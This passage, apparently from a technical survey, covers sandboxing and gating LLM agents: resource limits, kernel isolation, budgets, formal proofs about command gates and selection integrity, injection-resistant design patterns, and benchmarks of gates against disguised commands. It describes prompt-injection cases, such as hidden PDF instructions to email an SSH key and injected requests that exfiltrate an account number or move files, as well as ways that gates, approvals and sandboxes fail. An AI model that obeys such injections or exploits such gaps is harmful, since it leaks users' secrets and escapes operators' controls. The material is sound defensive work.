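2. The job scans the new image for known flaws and runs each registry action in it.
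3. The build service signs the digest and records where the image came from.
4. A person reviews the results, replaces the digest in the registry entry and changes the entry's version from 4 to 5.
5. The orchestrator loads the new registry between tasks and keeps the old digest in case someone needs to go back.

None of the model's available actions edit the registry, and the agent's processes have no password for the image store. If the agent notices an outdated library, it can mention this in its report, and a person can decide whether to act on it.

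An agent can also change its own image indirectly. If the build copies in the project's dependency list, an agent that edits the list also changes next week's image, so the reviewer has to see those edits. Automatic deployment creates another indirect route. Fotiou and colleagues use a program that watches the image store and deploys any new image that passes the checks. That suits many services, but if `publish_release` uploads a signed image to the store that also supplies the agent's own tools, the model could trigger an update just by choosing a permitted action.

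### Limits on a single call

Docker, the most common container software, sets no resource limits on containers by default, according to its page *Resource constraints*. Its limits rely on control groups, a Linux feature that measures and caps the resources a group of processes uses. *Secure Extensibility for System State Extraction via Plugin Sandboxing* (2019), which applied such limits to monitoring plugins, lists `--cpus`, `--memory` and `--pids-limit` as the main options. The `run_tests` entry already limits time, memory, processes and network access, and it should also limit CPU and storage.

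Memory is the most dangerous resource to leave unlimited. If the host runs short, the kernel starts killing processes to free some, and it may kill Docker or another important program. With a hard limit, the kernel kills a process inside the container instead. If this is the container's main process, the container stops with exit code 137, as CubePath's *Docker resource limits CPU and memory* explains. If it is a child process, the main process continues, and a test runner may report a failed test when the real cause was a lack of memory. A container with a limit of 2,048 MB and no swap setting can also use another 2,048 MB of swap (disk space used as extra memory) if the host has it. Setting `--memory` and `--memory-swap` to the same value prevents this.

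A CPU limit slows a container down without stopping it. By default, Docker divides time into periods of 100 milliseconds. With `--cpus=1.5`, the container can use 150 milliseconds of processor time per period, spread over several processors, and then has to wait for the next period. The `--cpu-shares` option only sets priorities when containers compete, so it has no effect on an idle machine. *GlucoAgent* also limits each program to a total of 8 seconds of CPU time. Linux can kill a process that exceeds such a total, but its standard setting counts each process separately, so every child process starts from zero.

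A program that keeps starting copies of itself can paralyse a machine while using little memory. With a process limit of 64, the kernel returns an error when the program tries to start a 65th process, and the first 64 keep running. Linux counts threads towards the limit too, so an operator should check how many a legitimate test run needs before setting it.

When storage runs out, writes fail with an error, and the result depends on how the program handles that error. *GlucoAgent* limits each file to 1 MiB, which still allows any number of small files. To cap the total, the operator can provide a scratch filesystem of fixed size and make everything else read-only. If the scratch filesystem is held in memory, its contents count towards the memory limit. Full disks may be fairly common. In AOS-Bench, Zhu and colleagues found signs of a full disk in 56 of 390 runs, although some of these may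 have been the model discussing the problem or recovering from it.

Docker has no option for the maximum running time, so the orchestrator has to enforce the limit. When time runs out, it must kill everything the command started, because background processes could otherwise keep running after the call ends. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), the command runs in its own session, a Linux grouping of processes, and an external watchdog kills the whole session. A process can leave a session by starting another one, so it is safer to stop the whole container. The orchestrator should also report a timeout as an unknown outcome, because a command like `publish_release` may have already made some files public when it is stopped.

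Systems often have several time limits, and the one an operator has in mind may not be the one that applies. AOS-Bench allowed 43,200 seconds for an agent's working phase but only 14,400 for a single request to the sandbox. In one set of 15 runs, every working phase lasted between 14,400 and 14,405 seconds.

*GlucoAgent* runs its container in an empty network namespace, which has no outside connection, so attempts to connect fail. SkillsBench's task format has a field that sets network access to `no-network`, `public` or `allowlist`. A task set to `allowlist` must name at least one permitted host, or the software won't load it. Li and colleagues chose this format over an on/off switch so that each task lists exactly the hosts it needs.

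*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software around a model, recommends leaving the network open by default for sandboxed commands, because installations and downloads otherwise need their own allowlists. It acknowledges that the only protection against a program leaking secrets is then to keep them out of the sandbox. An open network may be reasonable for an agent that writes its own commands. With a registry, the operator knows every command in advance, so `run_tests` can have no network access and `publish_release` can have access to only one server.

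Network controls inside the container are weaker than those enforced from outside it. RELIC's evaluator points the usual proxy settings at a closed port and restricts Python's function for opening connections. A program that ignored the proxy settings and connected without Python would bypass both, so these measures should only supplement a boundary outside the program's control.

### Privileges and kernels

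With a read-only root filesystem, a program can't replace `pytest` or a system library for the rest of the call. The program still needs a writable scratch directory and, for some actions, a writable copy of the project. *VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark for replacing vulnerable libraries, uses this setup and runs the agent as an ordinary user instead of root, the administrator account.

Linux also divides root's powers into capabilities, such as the power to change network settings. A test runner needs none of these, so the operator can remove them all. The "no new privileges" setting prevents a process from gaining powers by starting a program that has them. The broker in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) requires all these settings, along with a pinned image, before it starts a container.

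The writable project directory remains a weak point because a program inside the sandbox can write a startup file or a version-control hook there. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* points out that such a file may run later, outside the sandbox. The orchestrator can discard the copy after each call or exclude those files when it copies results back.

All of these restrictions depend on the kernel. In an ordinary container, programs send their requests, called system calls, directly to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let a program escape. gVisor intercepts these calls and handles most of them in a separate program that imitates a kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine.

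Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products on the same computer with default settings. They counted the distinct system calls that reached the host while a data-processing script ran. They also tested which of 14 kernel features used in past attacks were reachable from inside each product.

| Product | Type | Kernel inside the sandbox | Different host system calls | Risky features reachable, of 14 |
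|---|---|---|---|---|
| daytona | Ordinary container | The host's | 62 | 11 |
| gVisor | gVisor | Imitation | 41 | 5 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | Its own | 25 | 11 |
| e2b | MicroVM | Its own | 13 | 7 |
| arrakis | MicroVM | Its own | 8 | 12 |

The number of system calls follows the expected order, but the number of reachable risky features doesn't. Arrakis has the fewest system calls and the most reachable features, partly because programs inside it can reach the device that Linux uses to run virtual machines. A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, and in a microVM it usually belongs to the inner kernel, so the last column doesn't rank how easily an attacker could reach the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products overall. They considered only an operator who runs untrusted code on their own machines, not a service that has to keep customers apart.

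A separate kernel is worth the trouble for `run_tests`, which executes code the agent wrote. An ordinary container is probably enough for `show_version`. Cost and hardware also matter. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for training agents, notes that microVMs need either a physical server or a cloud machine that can itself run virtual machines.

### Budgets for a whole task

An agent can stay within every limit on a single call and still use far too much in total. Suppose each call may run for 300 seconds on 2 CPUs, and the agent makes 50 calls:

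50 × 300 seconds × 2 CPUs = 30,000 CPU-seconds, or 8 hours 20 minutes of processor time.

If the calls run one after another, this takes up to 4 hours 10 minutes. If the orchestrator allows ten at once, it could take 25 minutes, but the host then needs ten times the memory of a single call. An operator should therefore limit how many calls can run at once as well as the total. Control groups can be nested, so one group around all the agent's containers can cap their combined memory and CPU use at any moment. The orchestrator has to track the total over time.

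It can do this by reserving the maximum before each call:

CPU-seconds used + CPU-seconds reserved + maximum for the new call ≤ total budget.

Before each call, the orchestrator reserves the maximum CPU time the call may use, and it refuses the call if the remaining budget can't cover that reservation. When the call ends, the orchestrator replaces the reservation with the call's actual use. With a budget of 7,200 CPU-seconds and a maximum of 600 per call, an agent that always uses the maximum gets 12 calls. An agent that makes one call at a time and uses 90 CPU-seconds for each gets 74. If the orchestrator checked only past use, ten calls could start together just before the budget ran out and exceed it by almost 6,000 CPU-seconds.

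The total budget should cover the user's whole task rather than one conversation with the model, because an agent could otherwise get a new budget by starting a helper. RELIC includes an optional ledger that counts model calls and actions for the whole team of agents, but in the main experiments Du and colleagues set no hard cap on tokens, model calls or primary actions. The simulated company had a budget, but when its money ran out, the software recorded a violation and let the agents continue. This was enough to measure costs in an experiment, but an operator who wants to prevent excessive use needs the ledger to block further calls once the limit is reached.

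### Testing whether the limits work

A limit in a configuration file may have no effect. Zhu and colleagues set limits of 4 CPUs and 8 GiB of memory for every AOS-Bench container, and the container's own control-group data confirmed both figures. But the memory limit was never enforced. The researchers discovered this by sampling the containers' memory use, which exceeded 8 GiB in 12 of the 75 runs with the heaviest workload. The containers ran on gVisor, which separates programs from the host's kernel but can still fail to limit their memory.

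Common security audits would miss a memory limit that the system ignores. Under one rule in a widely used Docker checklist, which Datadog reproduces, the auditor reads the container's memory setting with `docker inspect`, which only detects a missing limit. CubePath suggests a better test: running a one-line program that requests 200 MB inside a container limited to 64 MB. If the program finishes normally, the limit doesn't work. Finding no recorded memory kills proves little, since AOS-Bench's containers had no usable counter for them.

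Network rules can fail in the same way. *Sandman* reports a live check of six groups of containers labeled as having no outgoing access. All six reached the internet, because only a modified version of the underlying software installed the rules that the label was supposed to activate. Another check found that outgoing traffic was blocked, but an unrelated container could connect to the sandboxes and run commands in them, which could have changed grading results. The service now requires a separate token for each sandbox and installs network rules that the sandboxed program can't alter. In a small test, these rules raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

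An operator can add a test action for each limit and run it through the same orchestrator, on the same hosts, as the real actions. One test starts 65 processes, and another fills the scratch directory. A third starts a background process and sleeps past the deadline, and the operator then checks that both processes are gone. The network test should try an outside address and the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that can return passwords. For file restrictions, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends trying to read and rename each forbidden path, rename the folder above it, and reach it through links, because a rule that blocks one of these may allow another.

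These tests should run again after any change to the host, the container software or the isolation product, because such changes don't alter the image's digest. If a test fails, the orchestrator should block every action that depends on the broken limit until someone repairs it.

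## What can be proved about a fixed list of actions

A test of a memory limit or network rule covers only the machine and time tested, while a proof can cover every output a model might produce, provided its assumptions hold. If an agent can only choose actions from a fixed list, researchers can prove confinement from a few premises about ordinary software. Selection integrity is harder to prove because it depends on what the model reads.

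### The finite action calculus

Manish Bhattarai and Minh Vu of Los Alamos National Laboratory give a mathematical description of a registry and its gate in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. They call it a finite action calculus and write it as

F = (A, T, P, σ)

A is a finite set of action types, T is a type system for their parameters, and P is a set of policy predicates, which are conditions on a proposed call, such as "the caller is a release manager". The authorisation function σ takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns allow or deny. The context includes the user's identity, the session's scope and labels recording where data came from. σ is deterministic and contains no language model.

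In the example registry, A contains the four action names, T limits `suite` to six labels, and P includes the check on the caller's role. σ is the series of tests the orchestrator performs before starting a process.

Only the set of action types has to be finite. Bhattarai and Vu's example is a research assistant with six actions, one of which is `SendEmail(to, subject, body)`. The body can be any text, so the assistant can send an unlimited number of different emails, and security depends more on the predicates. One of them forbids a body that contains confidential material unless a separate `Declassify` action has released it. If a PDF contains hidden instructions to email the user's private SSH key, the model may propose that email, but the gate blocks it because the key came from a confidential source.

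When the gate allows a call, a trusted program called an adapter turns it into a real tool invocation.

### The command gate theorem

Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem about this gate. If the gate implements σ correctly, no sequence of model outputs can make the system execute an action outside A, or an action for which σ answers deny. "Correctly" covers three requirements: σ is deterministic, it isn't a language model, and every action passes through it (complete mediation). They give no proof, but a short one is enough:

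1. Suppose the system executes action a with parameters p in context c.
2. By complete mediation, the gate must have allowed that exact call in that context.
3. The gate implements σ correctly, so σ(a, p, c) = allow.
4. σ allows only actions in A, so a is in A.
5. The executed action is therefore on the list and σ did not deny it. The same steps apply to every call in a sequence, whatever the model wrote earlier.

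The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it holds even if an attacker controls the model completely. It also makes little use of determinism, but determinism still matters because a gate that answered at random would let the model repeat a refused call until it went through.

The proof is short, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on whether its premises are true. Complete mediation fails if the agent can affect the world without going through the check, for example through the code that `run_tests` starts. The theorem covers the decision to start `pytest` but not anything `pytest` does afterwards.

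The gate can also be correct in the theorem's sense and do something its operator would not want. If someone mistakenly lists developers as permitted callers of `publish_release`, the gate will let developers publish. A similar problem arises when σ reads a record that the agent can edit. If a release depends on a file recording that the tests passed, an agent that can write to that file controls part of σ's input.

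The theorem is also about actions, which are only names. To get from names to commands, we need a premise about the adapter. Let R(a, p) be the command that the registry assigns to a call, and suppose that the adapter starts exactly that command. Then

commands that the orchestrator can start ⊆ {R(a, p) : σ(a, p, c) = allow for some context c}

For the example registry, the set on the right has at most 12 members. An adapter that pasted the parameters into a shell command would break this premise even if the gate worked perfectly. Bhattarai and Vu list the adapters among the components that operators must trust, along with the parser, the policy engine, the label checker and the audit log.

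They also separate authorisation from overall safety, since a user with permission to send email can still send a harmful message. Their paper sets targets, such as fewer than 5% false denials and a median decision time below 50 milliseconds, but it reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence about how hard the premises are to meet in a working system.

### A guarantee with an exception

A guarantee based on checking every action does not cover actions the software fails to check. *SafeOrchestrate* (Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls lamps, heaters, robot arms and other devices from requests in ordinary language. A language model turns each request into a logical formula, and the software extracts rules from the formula, each with a condition and one or more actions.

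The orchestrator reads the current state of the devices and finds the rules whose conditions are true. It then checks that a proposed action is compatible with the current state, all the other rules and any safety constraints. It does this with a solver, a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together. For example, one rule might start a conveyor belt when the robot arm is holding an item, and another might forbid starting the belt when a sensor detects an obstacle. If both conditions are true, the solver finds a contradiction and the belt stays still.

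But the orchestrator uses the solver only for rules with a single action. Ashfaq and colleagues write the condition for running an action t roughly as follows:

t may run if its rule's condition is true, and (the rule has exactly one action ⇒ the solver finds no conflict)

The arrow means "implies", and an implication is true whenever its first part is false. A rule with two actions therefore satisfies the bracketed part without any check. If the user also wants a warning light to come on whenever the belt starts, the conveyor rule has two actions, and by this formula the orchestrator would start the belt despite the obstacle.

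Ashfaq and colleagues disclose the exception and limit their guarantee accordingly. Their experiments provide little evidence about the solver, because the set of safety constraints was empty and none of the eight tasks produced a conflict between rules. The system performed every required action in all eight tasks, and in seven its sequence of calls matched the expected one. In the eighth, which controls several devices when someone arrives home or leaves, the match was 92% because the system performed an extra lighting action. They also give this task as an example of rules that bypass the solver. They don't claim that the missing check caused the extra action, and with no safety constraints to enforce, the solver might well have allowed it.

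Checking each action in a bundle, and then the whole bundle together, would close this gap. The solver would still enforce a formula written by a language model, however. If the model misinterprets the request but writes a valid formula, the solver checks actions against the wrong rules.

### Whether training can separate commands from data

Bhattarai and Vu argue that a gate outside the model is necessary because no amount of training can reliably teach a model to separate commands from data. According to their theorem, if trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model as one stream of tokens, with no label that a trusted program has verified, an attacker can write some text that the model will, with non-zero probability, treat as a trusted instruction.

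They sketch a proof that a model in this position has to recognise commands by their content, and attackers can write content too. An attacker can imitate a developer's message or search for strings that cross whatever boundary the model has learned. This is plausible, but being able to write any text doesn't guarantee that some text will work. For instance, nobody could fool a classifier that treats everything as data, although it would be useless because it would also ignore the user.

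The conclusion also doesn't establish how often failures happen. Under the usual formula for token probabilities, every token that the software hasn't ruled out has a probability above zero, so a model that samples from all of them can name any listed action by chance, even without an attacker. A non-zero probability of failure therefore means that success isn't certain, but failures could happen daily or once in a billion years.

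Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a formula that makes this easier to see. They imagine an ideal observer who looks at a model's internal representation of some text and guesses whether the text was trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ (1 − TV)

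TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The initial representations of individual tokens clearly overlap, since a word like "the" starts with the same representation wherever it came from. For later representations, which take context into account, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap instead of proving one.

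The impossibility result applies equally whether TV is 0.9, which gives an error rate of 5%, or 0.999998, which gives an error rate of one in a million. If an attacker made 50 independent attempts that succeeded at these rates, the probability of at least one success would be about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) at the 5% rate, but only about 0.005% at the one-in-a-million rate.

A low error rate doesn't prove safety either, because the formula averages over typical text and an attacker will look for the text most likely to cause an error. Bhattarai and Vu add that a 5% attack success rate isn't reassuring when one success can expose someone's credentials. This is a good argument about agents that hold credentials, but it is much less persuasive when an agent can only run tests in a throwaway environment.

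*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) studies a different defence, a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. It proves that such a wrapper can't make every output safe if it gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves safe prompts unchanged. A prompt exactly on the boundary of safety is very close to safe prompts, which the wrapper doesn't change, so the wrapper can't change the boundary prompt either. If risk rises steeply enough beyond the boundary, some unsafe prompts remain unsafe after rewriting. A gate avoids this problem because it can treat similar inputs very differently, for example by running `run_tests` and refusing `run_test`.

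These results suggest that training alone can't guarantee selection integrity in a model that reads untrusted text while choosing actions. None of them limits confinement, and Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude systems in which an external policy engine authorises tool calls.

### A formal definition of selection integrity

Selection integrity requires that, for a fixed user request, the agent's sequence of actions is the same for all untrusted data. Because models choose with some randomness, the definition has to compare probabilities:

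P(S = s | q, u) = P(S = s | q, u′) for every sequence s and all untrusted data u and u′

Here q is the user's request, and S is the sequence of calls, including their arguments. The model, the registry and the tool metadata stay fixed. If the equation holds, changing the untrusted data has zero steering effect on every possible target. In a weaker version, S includes only the action names, so the arguments can vary.

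*AgentSecBench* (2026) uses a similar definition. If the trusted instruction stays fixed, an adversary who changes something the agent observes must not be able to change a protected property of the agent's response or action. Security researchers call this kind of requirement noninterference.

The definition rules out some useful behaviour. Suppose a user asks the agent to run the billing tests and publish a beta if they pass. The test output is untrusted because code in the project influences it, but it should still determine whether `publish_release` runs. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a more lenient requirement, under which decisions may depend on the task-relevant content of untrusted data but not on irrelevant manipulation. This fits the example better, but someone has to decide what is relevant. It also may not stop an attacker who forges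 a passing test result, because that result is relevant to the task.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) avoids that judgement by comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same gate but never obeys untrusted text. Dongol counts the real agent as secure if any two values of the user's private data that an attacker can tell apart using an injection could also be told apart using some input to the reference agent.

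For example, an assistant might send its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker emails "send your calendar" without asking for a meeting, and the assistant obeys. Dongol accepts this, because an honest meeting request would have revealed the same calendar. It violates selection integrity, though, because the attacker's text triggered a call that the task didn't require. Dongol's framework also doesn't cover injections that cause harm without leaking anything, such as one that makes an agent publish unfinished software.

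A gate can't establish selection integrity by watching the agent, because the definition compares runs with different data and a gate observes only one run at a time. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove this for a closely related property in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. Their example is an assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If the assistant offers different times depending on whether a busy slot is a confidential interview, it leaks the reason, even though each message contains only free times. Any single run satisfies the property, because a violation takes at least two runs. A gate that never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, so it misses every violation.

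By the same reasoning, a designer who wants to guarantee selection integrity without blocking legitimate work has to control what the model reads before it chooses an action.

### The action-selector pattern

The most direct way to do this is never to show the model the results of its actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this the action-selector pattern. The model translates a request into one or more predefined calls, and software runs them. A shop's chatbot could use this pattern to fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password.

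Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe such agents as "immune" to prompt injection. For tool outputs, the claim is easy to prove. The model's choice depends only on the request q, the tool metadata m and the random numbers r used in sampling:

S = f(q, m, r)

The untrusted data u doesn't appear in the function, so changing it can't change S. The proof doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation.

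The guarantee holds only if no results can reach the model. An error message that quotes a file would break it, as would a conversation history that includes earlier results. If the orchestrator generated the list of test suites from folder names, anyone who could name a folder could put text in front of the model. Even when no results reach the model, the data can still affect what the chosen commands do.

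The immunity doesn't extend to the user's request, because q is an input to the function. A user may be malicious, or may paste in text from a website without noticing the instructions in it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting the request before the agent writes its reply, which protects the reply but not the choice of action, because the agent has already made it. In a stricter version of their chatbot, software compares each request with a list of approved requests and runs the closest match if it is similar enough. They acknowledge that an attacker can manipulate this comparison, so they argue from confinement, relying on every listed request being safe to run.

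Tool metadata is also an input, so the proof offers no protection if an outside supplier writes the names and descriptions.

The drawback of this pattern is that the agent can't react to anything it finds. Willison (2025) notes in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on the paper, that the agent can't read an email or retrieve a web page, though it can send the user to one. An operator can recover some of this ability by moving decisions into ordinary code. For example, a `publish_beta_if_tests_pass` action could run the tests and check the result without the model. The operator has to think of each such combination in advance.

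### Plans and quarantined models

Other designs let untrusted data back in but limit what it can change. In plan-then-execute, the model writes its whole list of calls before the agent reads any outside data. Asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. Someone who has planted text in a calendar entry can change the body of the email but can't add a call or, as Willison notes, change the recipient. Plan-then-execute therefore satisfies the weaker version of selection integrity, which covers only action names.

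The protection depends on the plan being complete. If a step is "email my regular collaborators", the agent has to find the recipients in the user's mail, and untrusted data can then influence who receives the message. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) notes that a fixed plan is a problem when it turns out to be wrong, and describes agents that replan after a failure. If the planner reads the failed step's output while replanning, untrusted data can influence the new plan.

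Some agents also give each step of the plan to another model that chooses its own tools. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving that model only the tools for the current step, so that, for example, it can't send an email while calculating a total.

Dongol considers a trusted program that follows the plan while the model can still make extra calls. In one example, a user asks an agent that holds their account number only to summarize an email, but the email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number. A fence prevents the leak by revoking the web-fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. Dongol proves that injections reveal nothing beyond what the plan could already reveal if the gate revokes every tool an injection could call, does so no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores them.

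Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theorem as part of a formal proof development of about 31,600 lines. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call, that when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on secrets or on the gate's responses, and that the attacker can't observe when messages are sent. It also assumes that the gate checks every call and that tool descriptions are trustworthy. The restrictions prevent agents from completing some tasks. For example, an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to it.

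Human approval can replace the fence, but its scope matters. In another of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, and the gate treats this as permission to send the next email, whatever it contains. An injected call uses the approval first and sends private data. The gate then blocks the user's real reply because the approval has been used up. Tying the approval to the exact text of the reply prevents this leak.

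In the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data. That data goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an email address from a web page, ordinary software stores the address in a variable, and the privileged model receives only the variable's name. The software inserts the address when it runs the call. An attacker can still corrupt the address, so a message may go to the wrong person. In a related system called CaMeL, the privileged model writes a whole program in advance.

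Designers sometimes let the privileged model read a restricted answer from the quarantined model. A yes-or-no answer gives untrusted data one bit of influence over the next choice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest allowing method names of up to 30 characters from outside documentation. Willison doubts that this is safe and gives `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()` as an example of a name that could cause trouble (`rm -rf` deletes files without confirmation). Thirty letters, digits and underscores can carry up to about 179 bits, more than enough for an instruction.

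| Design | What the choosing model reads | What untrusted data can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent loop | The request and every result | Which actions run, in what order and with what arguments |
| Action-selector | The request only | What the chosen commands find when they run |
| Plan-then-execute | The request, until the plan is complete | The contents of arguments that the plan leaves open |
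| Dual LLM | The request, variable names and any restricted answers | The values of variables, and later choices that depend on restricted answers |

Researchers have begun to prove such limits for the software that runs agents as well as for abstract designs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label recording its source. It gives a machine-checked proof of a probabilistic form of noninterference for the program that actually calls the model. The guarantee does not cover what an attacker might learn from whether a program finishes.

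### Permitted commands that combine harmfully

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare several designs for an assistant that finds and organises files on a computer, judging their usefulness without measuring it. With a full shell, the assistant can in principle do every task they consider, but a malicious file could make it run any command. Confirming each command is tiresome for users, and many wouldn't understand what they were approving. The action-selector pattern prevents injections from files but loses most of the model's ability to search by meaning, which was the reason for using a model.

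Plan-then-execute recovers some of that ability, though it fails when the right command depends on an earlier result. An injected instruction can also misuse the commands in the plan. Suppose an assistant tidying a folder commits to using only `find`, which searches for files, and `mv`, which moves them. An injected instruction could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The assistant would still be using only the planned commands, because the damage comes from their arguments and from passing the output of one to the other.

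Their preferred design has a separate quarantined model examine each file and return only a yes-or-no answer or a category from a fixed list. A malicious file can then affect only how it is handled itself, though it may still be put in the wrong place. Some tasks can't be divided this way, and the controlling model may struggle to plan the others.

Fixed arguments make such combinations less likely but don't eliminate them. In the example registry, `build_docs` might copy a configuration file containing a password into the documentation folder, and `publish_release` might then upload that folder. *AGATE* (2026) calls this kind of attack compositional, because the harm is spread over operations that can each be legitimate.

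The command gate theorem doesn't rule out these attacks, but σ can use history if the operator includes it in the context. Bhattarai and Vu give a rule that blocks reading confidential material immediately after untrusted input unless the user confirms it. Pandey and colleagues tested a live agent whose disclosures could combine to exceed what its user had consented to, even though each action passed its own check. This happened in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether actions matched the user's intent made no measurable difference, while a guard that tracked the combination eliminated the violations.

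An operator with a short registry can look for dangerous combinations of calls before deployment. The 12 calls in the example make 144 ordered pairs, few enough for the operator to run each one in a test environment and inspect the result. These tests would catch the leaked password if the test project contained a similar configuration file, but they could miss a combination that needs three calls or depends on files that appear later.

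## Tests of programs that check actions before they run

The command gate theorem guarantees confinement only if the gate works as intended and every action passes through it. Researchers test these conditions by sending hostile actions to a working gate and counting how many get through. Most of the gates tested also accept shell commands, which are harder to check than entries in a short registry.

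### Jing's benchmark

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Qishuai Jing, an independent researcher, tests a gate that accepts both shell text and structured records. The adversary controls everything the agent outputs but can't change the gate, its policy or its log. The benchmark has 313 cases:

- 54 ordinary tasks
- 74 openly dangerous actions
- 122 dangerous actions in disguise
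- 31 attempts to alter an approved action or misuse an approval
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file or a log that the gate can't write to

Jing froze the benchmark before running it on eight versions of the system. Five of the disguised commands can't run on the test machine, so the main results cover the other 117.

The gate can allow an action, deny it or ask a person. In the main results, an "ask" decision counts as if the action ran, because an agent working alone might approve its own requests. If a person had been supervising, some of the successful attacks in this table would have waited for approval.

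| Version | Successful attacks | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no gate | 115 of 117 | 98.3% | 94.0–99.5% |
| Gate that checks command strings | 51 of 117 | 43.6% | 35.0–52.6% |
| Full gate | 36 of 117 | 30.8% | 23.1–39.6% |
| Full gate and operating-system sandbox | 9 of 117 | 7.7% | 4.1–14.0% |
| Structured records only | 4 of 18 | 22.2% | 9.0–45.2% |

The string gate stopped 64 attacks, the full gate another 15, and the sandbox another 27. No step let through an attack that the previous one had stopped. The full gate differs from the string gate in several ways, so the results don't tie the extra 15 to one mechanism. The last step adds only the sandbox, so the extra 27 are much more clearly due to it.

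The 22.2% rate for the version that accepts only structured records can't be ranked against the other rates, although it looks better than the full gate's. Only 18 of the 117 attacks can be written as structured records, and they are a different mix from the full set. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 45%. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about structured records, the closest thing in it to a registry.

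Some openly dangerous actions got through, as well as disguised attacks. The complete system, with its sandbox, had a false-allow rate of 23.0%, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous actions.

The gate alone refused none of the 54 ordinary tasks. With the sandbox added, Jing first counted 11 refusals, then found that five were read-only commands that the analysis had mistaken for writes. The corrected false-denial rate is 6 of 54, or 11.1%. The remaining six refusals occurred because the gate allows writes to the workspace and the temporary directory, while the sandbox allows them only in the session's working directory. An operator could avoid this mismatch by generating both sets of rules from the same registry entry.

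### Simulated and real results

The 7.7% figure comes from a simplified simulation of the sandbox. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect.

The close match is misleading because the simulation also predicted five effective attacks among the 94, but none of them was among the five that occurred. Three of the actual attacks deleted files inside the agent's workspace, and in a fourth, files the agent had created made the result unclear. The fifth deleted a file outside the workspace. The simulation missed this possibility because it modeled a sandbox that blocks writes as also blocking deletions.

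A second experiment gives better evidence that the sandbox works. Jing ran 88 attacks with and without it. Removing the sandbox let 45 more attacks run, and every attack that ran with the sandbox also ran without it. In the first attempt without the sandbox, two commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

One person wrote the gate, the attacks and the correct answers, and ran everything on one Windows 11 machine. Attacks the author didn't think of are missing from both the policy and the benchmark, and the percentages may be quite different on another system. The finding that a sandbox stops attacks a gate misses is more likely to hold elsewhere, because the paired experiment on the real sandbox also supports it.

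### Asking a model to act as the gate

A simpler alternative is to tell the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra and asked each to judge 150 of the cases five times. Of the 2,250 calls, 2,164 produced a usable answer. The models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous actions and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

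| System | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 | 1 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 of 59 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 | 0 of 30 |
| Full gate and sandbox | 9 of 117 | 6 of 54 |

The models' rows show the majority answer for each case. The results for the gate and the models cover different numbers of cases, so only the large difference in permitted attacks is informative.

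Counting "ask" as execution matters even more here. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its answers, and its 59 permitted attacks include any it asked about. A person reading those requests might have stopped some of the attacks. The comparison covers the case where an agent can approve its own requests, and probably makes the models look worse than they would be under supervision.

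The models were also inconsistent, even though Jing set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. All five answers to a case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker whose action was blocked could submit it again and might get a different answer.

### Approvals that work once

A gate that requires a person's approval has to record the answer, and an attacker may be able to misuse that record. An early version of Jing's system tied each approval to a description of the action, so an agent could get a script approved and then change it before it ran. In a live test, two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file.

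The gate now records a hash of the exact bytes a person approved, and both the gate and the executor recompute it before anything runs. After this fix, none of the seven attempts ran. In the main benchmark, the system blocked 61.3% of altered actions without the executor's check and 90.3% with it. Dongol's example of an approved reply leads to the same rule.

An agent could also reuse an old approval. The system blocked 77.8% of these attempts at first, and 100% after Jing made each approval valid for a single use. The executor itself records each use, so a failure elsewhere can't leave a used approval valid.

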